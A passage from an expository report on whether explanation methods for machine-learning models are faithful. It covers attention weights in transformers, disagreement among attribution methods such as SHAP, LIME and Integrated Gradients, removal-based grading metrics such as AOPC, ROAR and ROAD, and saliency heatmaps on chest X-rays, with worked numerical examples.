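| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
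| From the trained network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The trained network's weights helped in all four tasks, so they mark words useful for predicting the label. But this is closer to target association than to model dependence, because a word can help another network predict the label even if the first network makes little use of it.

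Wiegreffe and Pinter produced their own version of the altered weights with the adversarial network in the last row. They trained this complete second network to reproduce the first one's outputs while moving its attention elsewhere. On film reviews, its outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while the distance between the two sets of weights was 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. They concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, though less so than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

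Even this does not prove that either network's attention is unfaithful. The second network is a different model and may depend on different words, just as a model could diagnose Jack from his blood protein instead of his heart rate. Comparing the two networks' leave-one-out scores would show whether the words they depend on differ in the same way as their attention weights.

The two sides also use "explanation" differently. Jain and Wallace mean an account of which words were responsible for the output, so if two very different heatmaps fit one prediction, neither can be that account. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, and that some researchers want only a plausible story, which people would have to judge. They accept that alternative explanations are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a faithful account. The two sides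 therefore disagree little about the evidence. In both papers, attention weights contain some information about useful words and correlate weakly with the effect of removing a word.

### Attention in large language models

Current language models are transformers, which have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. These models often place a large share of attention on the first token of a text (a token is a word or part of one), even when it has little meaning. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, trace the problem to what the weights multiply. The layer's output is $o=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$, where the value vector $v_j$ is what token $j$ supplies. They propose scoring a token by the share of the output that it provides in the output's own direction:

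$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o,v_j).$$

In an example with two tokens whose values are single numbers, the first has a weight of 0.8 and a value of −0.1, and the second has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The output is $-0.08+0.4=0.32$. The first token, which gets most of the attention, therefore contributes −25% of the output, and the second contributes 125%.

Cunningham and Cirone tested the scores on four models with seven or eight billion parameters by removing high-scoring or low-scoring tokens and measuring how much worse each model predicted the text. Raw attention did worst, multiplying it by the length of the value vector helped, and the full formula did best. They left out first tokens and similar ones because removing them would have distorted the comparison. They also found that these tokens suppress weak information from the rest of the text.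 A model may therefore depend on them even though they mean nothing, so the experiment measures a narrower construct than model dependence.

Averaging attention equally over all heads is another source of error. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) explicitly define a token as influential if removing it would make the response much less likely. They gave a model a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three relevant distances, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

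They therefore learned a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$ and scored each passage $s$ as $\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$. To fit the coefficients, they removed random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the response changed. On new texts, the weighted scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every text, even on a model for which the plain average did poorly. Attention thus contains usable information about which passages the model depends on, but fitting the coefficients needed to extract it takes about 64,000 runs of the model.

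*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of what attention can miss. The experimenters told a language model not to use a certain word, but it sometimes did. Where the word was otherwise very likely, its mention in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word and 1.2% when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. Reliability is also a problem. Caraker and colleagues ranked the words of ten sentences by attention in ten slightly altered copies of a language model, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.64. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the copies.

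*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when methods made for measuring importance already exist. Some of those methods also have trouble with transformers. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined a version of relevance propagation that splits the score equally between two multiplied numbers. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24.

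You et al. found that in BERT, a version that ignores the attention weights and passes the whole score through the value vectors agreed better with leave-one-out scores. Models that write out their reasoning also need scores for indirect influence, since the prompt affects the answer through the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds this indirect influence to five existing methods. In one set of 40 tests that altered the input, this improved the results every time, by 11% on average.

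### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about explanation methods in general, not only attention. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

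Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four concern the top $k$ features:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two, Spearman's rank correlation and the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, can be calculated over any set of features that interests the user.

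Suppose Jack is 51 instead of 50, which avoids a tie, and compare the gradient with Integrated Gradients from the average patient.

| Feature | Gradient | Rank | Integrated Gradients | Rank | Rank difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Hour of admission | 1.5 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Age | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Blood protein | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The top two are age and hour in one list and heart rate and hour in the other, so the top-2 overlap is $\tfrac12$. Spearman's correlation for $n$ features is

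$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot 8}{4\cdot 15}=0.2.$$

Three of the six pairs are in the same order, which would make Kendall's $\tau$ zero. Both columns are exactly correct for the same linear model, although a user would see severe disagreement between them.

The main experiment compared LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values from a sample of coalitions), the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. On data about 4,937 criminal defendants, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed well with either method in the second. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.

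Feature agreement looked better than most of the other measures, but the data had only seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, and always at least 60%.

On news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. Eight features were in both methods' top tens, but the methods agreed on the order of only 20 of the 28 pairs of these features, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

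Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations of predictions about the defendants and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and Gradient×Input 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. In about another third, they said that one explanation fitted intuition better, which is a judgment of plausibility. Other participants said that they used LIME or SHAP for tabular data.

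Fourteen of these people had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and five described no way of deciding. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness, but faithfulness metrics also disagree with each other. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of the 14 people.

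### Error or different constructs

When methods disagree, at least one may be measuring the intended construct badly, or they may be measuring different constructs correctly, as in Jack's table. Krishna and colleagues lean towards the first reading when they suggest that complex models make it harder for methods to find "the true explanation", but their results for the defendants fit the second at least as well.

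The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients measure something close to contribution. One of the models was a logistic regression. For that model, the first two methods rank features by the size of their coefficients, and the other two rank them by coefficient times value if the baseline is zero. The methods within each pair must therefore produce identical rankings, but the two pairs will disagree whenever the feature values differ enough, even if every calculation is correct.

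The same distinction could explain a data scientist's complaint in one of the interviews. The data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another, and trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. Both explanations could be right if the applicant had never been bankrupt, as with John's score for delinquent payments.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share the same value function, baseline, path and way of altering the input. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units. This is sensible, but agreement between two methods that match in every respect shows only reliability.

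### What a Campbell and Fiske matrix would need

A matrix like Campbell and Fiske's needs at least two constructs and two techniques to tell the two readings apart. For attribution scores, the constructs could be model dependence and contribution, and the techniques could be calculating gradients and altering inputs. The gradient and LIME would measure model dependence, provided LIME's alterations are small enough to estimate a slope. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP would measure contribution relative to the same baseline.

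| Pair of methods | What they share | Correlation if the scores reflect the construct | Correlation if they reflect the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and LIME | Construct | High | Low |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | Construct | High | Low |
| Gradient and Integrated Gradients | Technique | Lower | High |
| LIME and SHAP | Technique | Lower | High |
| Gradient and SHAP | Neither | Lower | Low |
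| LIME and Integrated Gradients | Neither | Lower | Low |

If the first two correlations are high and the rest are lower, disagreement between the gradient and SHAP is harmless, since they measure different things. If the first two are low, at least one method in each pair measures its construct badly. Campbell and Fiske found that in much of psychology, scores depended more on the measurement technique than on the trait being measured. In a 1937 study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box.

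Krishna and colleagues' results for news articles look similar. Integrated Gradients correlated more with the other gradient-based methods than with KernelSHAP, even though Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both divide the difference between the model's output and a baseline output among the features. This suggests that technique affected those scores more than the construct did, unless the two methods used different baselines.

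The matrix would also need cases in which the constructs give different rankings. If every feature were equally far from its baseline, slope and contribution would rank the features of a linear model identically, and correlations could not distinguish the two. Each method should also be run several times on the same model and input, because scores that correlate weakly from one run to the next cannot correlate strongly with another method's scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the idea on a large scale. It checks whether, among 56 tests of AI models, those that supposedly measure the same concept rank the models more similarly than those that measure different concepts.

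High agreement between two methods would not show that either is correct, even if they worked quite differently, because they could have the same fault. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both gave a score of 1 to a model that was rising at the input and to one that was falling. Developers can also create agreement through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals in training a model, which changes the model without establishing that either method describes it correctly.

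*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checks SHAP against measured effects instead of against other attribution methods. The features it scores are patterns of activity inside a language model, which a second network extracts. When the researchers intervened on these features, most of the associations between scores and effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers could use the scores to identify sentiment they had added to a text, with an AUROC of 0.79, but for sentiment they had deleted, the figures were 0.52 and 0.51, barely better than guessing.

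## Removing features to grade an explanation

When attribution methods disagree, researchers usually grade them by removing features. They delete or replace the features that a method scored highest, run the model again and record how far the output falls. A large fall counts in the method's favour, because losing important features should change the prediction. The test is appealing because it needs no planted watermark and compares the scores with the model's behaviour instead of with other scores. But it can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, depending on how features are removed and how the fall is measured.

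### How the metrics work

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight of these metrics in a common notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's output for the prediction in question, and $x^{(k)}$ the input without its $k$ highest-scoring features. Plotting $s(x^{(k)})$ against $k$ gives the perturbation curve. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall over $L$ steps:

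$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x^{(k)})\big]$$

In Jack's case, removing a feature could mean replacing its value with the average patient's.

| Features removed | Output, in the order of Integrated Gradients | Output, in the order of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 62 |
| 1 | 32 (heart rate) | 62 (age) |
| 2 | 20 (hour) | 50 (hour) |
| 3 | 20 | 20 (heart rate) |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
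| AOPC | 31.2 | 19.2 |

The gradient scores lower even though all its slopes are correct. It ranks age first, but Jack is already of average age, so resetting his age to the average doesn't change the prediction. AOPC therefore measures how well a method ranks features by their contribution relative to the values that replace them.

Infidelity, a metric from Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, reverses the verdict. It multiplies each score $\phi_i$ by the change $I_i$ in its feature, adds up the products, and compares the sum with the actual change in output, averaged over many changes:

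$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i\phi_i I_i-\big[s(x)-s(x-I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better, and the gradient's is zero because it predicts every change in Jack's linear model. Read the same way, the Integrated Gradients scores predict that one beat fewer would lower his risk by 30 points and that a year of age would make no difference. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of infidelity that first multiplies all the scores by the best-fitting constant. This can't correct the score for age, because the slope is 2 and a score of 0 stays 0 whatever it is multiplied by.

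Another metric, which some researchers call faithfulness, removes one feature at a time and correlates the resulting falls in the model's output with the features' scores. For Jack, the correlation is 1 for Integrated Gradients and 0.02 for the gradient. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used this metric, among others, to compare LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation, another name for leave-one-out scoring, calculates its scores in almost the same way as the metric calculates the falls. With the same replacement values, it would get a perfect grade by construction, so the grade would be no evidence in its favour.

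Some explanations of text only select a set $R$ of words, without scoring them. Jay DeYoung and colleagues grade these by comprehensiveness, the fall in output when $R$ is missing, and sufficiency, the fall when only $R$ is left:

$$\text{COMP}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x\text{ with only }R)$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores are good. Suppose again that a model outputs 1, which raises an alarm, if Jack's heart rate or blood protein is high, and 0 otherwise. Both are high. An explanation that selects only heart rate has a sufficiency score of 0, the best possible, because heart rate alone sets off the alarm. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible here, because blood protein still sets off the alarm when heart rate is removed. If the model needed both to be high, the same explanation would score 1 on each metric, the best comprehensiveness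 and the worst sufficiency.

Researchers can also remove the least relevant features first, in which case a slow fall in the perturbation curve indicates a good explanation. Or they can start from a blank image and restore the most relevant pixels first. Gevaert and colleagues point out that both methods produce the same images, since restoring the top $k$ pixels is the same as removing all the others. They also propose counting how many of the top pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. A curve for "dog" alone would not show this change if the output for "cat" rose above the output for "dog" while the latter hardly fell.

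### Inputs the model has never seen

The output can fall even if the missing feature did not matter. Blanking part of a photograph leaves a patch with sharp edges, and a network that has never seen such patches may respond to them arbitrarily. The fall then reflects both the loss of the feature and the response to the patch, just as permutation importance mixed the loss of information about pregnancy with the model's response to records of pregnant men. Sufficiency is especially prone to this problem because it is measured by removing most of the input. Keeping the top 5% of a 179-word film review leaves nine words that probably do not form a sentence.

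The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels, and Gevaert and colleagues find a drawback in each common choice. Replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour hardly changes those already close to it. Random colours destroy more information but add fine-grained noise that photographs do not normally contain. Blurring keeps the picture more natural but may leave the information in place. For their deletion curves, they remove at most 15% of the pixels, which keeps the images closer to real ones but leaves the ranking of the other 85% untested.

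### Retraining on the altered images

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. They calculate a saliency map for every training image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, and train a new network of the same design on the altered images. The new network has seen such patches throughout its training, so if it is still much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels must have carried information. Each combination of method and removal level needs its own network, so the procedure takes a lot of computation. It also can only grade a method as a whole, not a single map.

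Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it tests the data instead of the model. A retrained network can use features that the original did not, as Jack's hospital could switch to the protein without losing accuracy. ROAR would therefore penalise an explanation for putting heart rate first, even though the original model used heart rate. Like leave-one-covariate-out, ROAR detects whether a feature adds information that the others lack. Removal tests in general also favour explanations that give suppressors high scores, since removing suppressors makes predictions worse.

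Retraining creates another problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map highlights the object, and blanking out the highlighted pixels leaves a patch that shows where the object was. The retrained network can use the patch to be right every time, so ROAR measures no loss of accuracy and gives the good map a low score.

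Rong and colleagues analyse this leak with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount that knowing $A$ tells us about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of missing pixels) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the test should measure. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask, and $I(C;M\mid x')$ is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. In the left-or-right task with equally likely classes, the mask carries one bit and the surviving background carries none. If a reserved colour marks the missing pixels, the altered image reveals the mask, so the last term is zero. The total is $0+1-0=1$ bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

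A leak can also raise a grade. Some tests keep only the highest-scoring features. If a method always highlighted the top left pixel for dogs and the bottom right pixel for cats, a retrained network could tell dogs from cats by the position of the one remaining pixel. The method would then get a perfect grade for a worthless explanation. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) cites this danger as a reason not to retrain a network for each method.

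### Repairs to the removal test

Rong and colleagues propose Remove and Debias (ROAD), which fills in the missing pixels by interpolating from the surrounding ones and adding noise. This makes the mask hard to recover from the image, so $I(C;M)$ and $I(C;M\mid x')$ nearly cancel. They usually don't cancel exactly, because the mask and the image both depend on the class and so share some information. With ROAD, skipping the retraining cut computation by up to 99% without significantly changing the results. Rankings of Integrated Gradients and two smoothed variants also became more consistent between the two orders of removal.

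Skipping the retraining also has the advantage that the test again concerns the original network. However, the greater consistency makes the test more reliable, not necessarily more valid. The repair also works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes. A missing pixel usually resembles the pixels around it, but Jack's heart rate can't be estimated by averaging his age and his hour of admission.

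Jethani and colleagues use a fix that also works for text and medical signals. They train one network on inputs with random parts missing, then use it to grade every method. The masks used in training are unrelated to the class, so the network cannot learn to predict the class from them. But the network is trained to predict the true label, so the test, like ROAR, is more about the data than about any particular model.

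They prove that the label can leak even then, through the choice of which values to show. Suppose a disease has two independent tests, each positive half the time. The disease is present in 90% of patients with two positive results, 50% of those with one, and 10% of those with none. For a patient with one positive and one negative result, no model can predict the diagnosis with better than 50% accuracy. But suppose an explanation method has access to the diagnosis and keeps only the test that agrees with it. A positive result by itself implies a 70% chance of illness, and a negative result by itself implies a 70% chance of health. A model shown only the chosen test therefore gives the correct diagnosis a 70% probability in either case, so one test seems to predict better than both together.

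Jethani and colleagues show that popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, can leak in this way because they score features for or against a chosen class. Keeping only the highest scores removes the evidence against that class. In one example, a discharge summary implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation omits the word "denies" from "denies chest pain". Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true one prevents the leak on average. A single explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it is, and a test that restores the top features first would give that explanation a higher score as a result.

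### Reliability checks on the metrics

Researchers seldom know the correct explanation, so in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether the metrics were reliable, which they must be to be valid. They used one small convolutional network that was 86% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each of 10,000 test images, they drew maps with the gradient, Gradient×Input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of relevance propagation), and used an edge detector as a control. They graded the maps by the faithfulness correlation and by AOPC, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

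They treated the images as raters and asked how consistently these raters ranked the methods. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the images disagree with how much they would disagree if each one ranked the methods at random:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{actual disagreement}}{\text{disagreement of random rankings}}$$

Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which consistently ranked low. For the faithfulness correlation, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

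Even a perfect metric could produce low values of alpha. If the gradient describes the network better on frogs and SHAP describes it better on ships, the metric should rank the two methods differently from image to image. Correlations between metrics, calculated for the same method over the same images, are better evidence of whether the metrics are valid.

| Metrics compared | Lowest and highest correlation over the five kinds of map |
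|---|---|
| AOPC with average colour and with random colours (most relevant first) | 0.57 and 0.77 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, and faithfulness correlation | 0.00 and 0.34 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, and faithfulness correlation | −0.22 and −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 and 0.77 |

The first row compares two versions of one metric that remove exactly the same pixels, but they agree only moderately. The positive correlation in the last row probably indicates disagreement. A good map should have a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels go first and a low AOPC when the least relevant go first, so two orders that agreed about which maps were good would correlate negatively, unless the team had reversed one of the signs beforehand. The most likely explanation is that some pictures are easy to disrupt whichever pixels change. AOPC scores for different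 methods also rose and fell together across images, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67. Tomsett and colleagues count this as a kind of reliability, but it could equally mean that the score depends heavily on the picture and less on the map.

Changing the order of removal also reversed the ranking of the methods. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, either Gradient×Input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient×Input came last. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, did well because it gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and repainting those areas removes little information that the network relies on.

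Gradient×Input and SHAP had a different problem because they give negative scores to evidence against the prediction. Ranking from low to high removes the most negative pixels first, as though they were the least relevant. Removing that evidence should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the images, so the output had little room to rise. On images where the network was at most 80% confident, both methods did better than random removal.

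Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one network, not a general finding. Gevaert and colleagues later compared 13 metrics and 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, and again found that the metrics seemed to measure different things. An attribution method that did well on one dataset did not necessarily do well on another.

Fresz and Loercher, who borrowed these reliability checks, grade maps without removing anything. They take four pictures familiar to the network from training, two of the class in question and two of other classes, arrange them in a square, and calculate how much of the positive score falls on the two pictures of that class. The test assumes that evidence for a class occurs only in pictures of that class. This assumption would fail if the network associated horses with grass and one of the other pictures showed a dog on a lawn.

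### Comparing metrics with a known answer

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to test validity directly. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. A decision tree predicts by following a path of questions about single pixels. They gave the pixels on the path a score based on impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each question, and gave every other pixel zero. They regarded these explanations as perfect, so each metric should have returned its ideal value. None of the four did, and the best was 30% off. They concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

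Their answer key is open to question, though. In the two-feature regression tree that SHAP misdescribes, changing $x_2$ alone cannot alter the output at $(1,1)$. Rewriting the tree to split on $x_2$ first would leave its function unchanged but put $x_2$ on the path for $(1,1)$, and the "perfect" explanation could then give $x_2$ a positive score. A removal metric should penalise that explanation. Impurity also isn't in the same units as the output, so there was little reason to expect an infidelity of zero. Some of the 30% may therefore come from errors in the answer key.

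*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compared seven metrics for grading explanations with clinical evidence. It applied them to eight attribution methods, using brain MRI scans from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. The clinical evidence consisted of local differences in brain tissue, associations between the outcome and the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' assessments. Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with this evidence, and the network's architecture often influenced the grades. Only robustness, the stability of a method's maps across networks trained from different random starting points, did well throughout.

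Clinical evidence is a good criterion for target association but a poor one for faithfulness. If a network recognised dementia by a flaw in the scanner, a faithful map would highlight that flaw, and radiologists would rightly call the highlighted area irrelevant. So the negligible correlations do not show that the other metrics measure faithfulness badly. Robustness also has a weakness, since an edge detector is perfectly robust simply because it draws the same map for every network. The study supports using robustness to find maps that match known anatomy, at least among established methods, but not to find out what a particular network relies on.

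### Three explanations in conflicting orders

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which the metrics conflict even though every number is exact. Their model has four features, each either present or absent, and removing a feature never raises the model's output.

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
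| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

Removing each feature alone from the full set therefore lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations, using the two highest-scoring features as the selected set for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This report adds AOPC values to their example, calculated from the same outputs.

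| Scores of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | AOPC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 13.2 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 11.6 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 12.2 |

Infidelity here compares each feature's score with the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. The explanation 12, 3, 2, 1 matches the four drops exactly. The explanation 2, 4, 3, 1 misses them by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its mean squared error is $102/4=25.5$. But features 1 and 2 together produce an output of only 1 without the others, which gives the first explanation a very poor sufficiency score of 19. The same low output gives the last explanation the best comprehensiveness score, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2. No two of the four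 metrics rank the explanations in the same order.

### Different claims or faulty measures

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of scores can be judged accurate only once someone specifies what it claims. The list 12, 3, 2, 1 could be a prediction of how much the model's output would drop when each feature is removed, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top two features. To build a metric, somebody has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. On this view, an auditor should choose the metric that fits the explanation's use rather than expect one metric to be best for every purpose.

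Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead treat every metric as an estimate of the same quantity, the distance between an explanation and the true explanation. If they are right, metrics that disagree cannot all be accurate, and the remedy is to build better ones. The four-feature example is strong evidence against this as a general account, because its metrics disagree without any sampling error or unfamiliar inputs, and each correctly measures something that a person might reasonably want to know.

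That does not make every metric sound. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the differences cannot be measurement error because their notation reproduces each metric exactly, so the metrics must define different quantities. But a faulty metric also defines some quantity exactly, so a metric should be judged by whether anyone has a reason to want the quantity it defines. The edge detector's success is easier to defend by this standard than it first seems, because if a network can still recognise a picture from its edges, the edges do suffice. Removing SHAP's most negative pixels as though they were irrelevant is much harder to defend, because a strongly negative score indicates that a pixel is relevant and counts against the prediction.

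The replacement value can be part of the question or a source of measurement error, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. Jack's doctor wants to know why his risk differs from the average patient's, so the average is part of the question. Hardly anyone wants to know why a model's output for a photograph of a frog differs from its output for the same photograph with some pixels in random colours. If two methods swap ranks when the replacement changes from average to random colours, the most likely cause is measurement error. A researcher can check for this by repeating the test with several replacements before reporting a winner.

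## Heatmaps on chest X-rays and tests with people

Hospitals usually judge a heatmap by comparing it with what a doctor sees. If a network reports pneumonia and the map highlights the infected part of the lung, the network seems to have found the disease where a radiologist would. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that such maps are usually shown so that a doctor can check whether the model focuses on the same areas she does.

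Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They judged that 95% of the heatmaps corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality, and gave the full set an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. But all 100 came from correct classifications, so the review didn't test whether heatmaps for wrong answers look equally good. If they do, a doctor can't use them to catch an error.

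These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If an X-ray shows both a collapsed lung and the drain that a surgeon inserted to treat it, a network could recognise the condition from either one.

| Network relies on | Map highlights | Map matches the expert | Map matches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Lung | Yes | Yes |
| Lung | Drain | No | No |
| Drain | Lung | Yes | No |
| Drain | Drain | No | Yes |

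A doctor who sees the lung highlighted cannot tell whether the network relies on the lung or the drain. If it relies on the drain, it will miss collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet. Even a map that matches both the areas an expert would mark and the areas the network uses may not improve anyone's decisions, so its usefulness has to be tested in an experiment with people.

### How closely heatmaps match radiologists

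*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. The methods were GradCAM and two relatives, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline) and occlusion (which covers parts of the image). Two radiologists outlined ten findings on X-rays from Stanford, and their outlines were used as the answer key. Three other radiologists marked the same images to show how closely experts match each other.

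The researchers measured the overlap between a highlighted area $A$ and the outline $B$ as

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

and also the hit rate, the share of cases in which the single most important point fell inside the outline. The two can disagree. For one patient with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest pixel was a hit.

GradCAM generally did best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% worse and its hit rate 65.9% worse. The gap was also generally larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. But for two findings, GradCAM overlapped the answer key better than the radiologists did.

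Coarse resolution probably explains part of the gap. In one common network, GradCAM starts from a 10 by 10 grid for an image 320 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a lesion measures 16 by 16 pixels and the map highlights the one cell that contains it, the overlap is $256/1024=0.25$, even if the network relied only on the lesion. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether poor localisation comes from the model or the saliency method.

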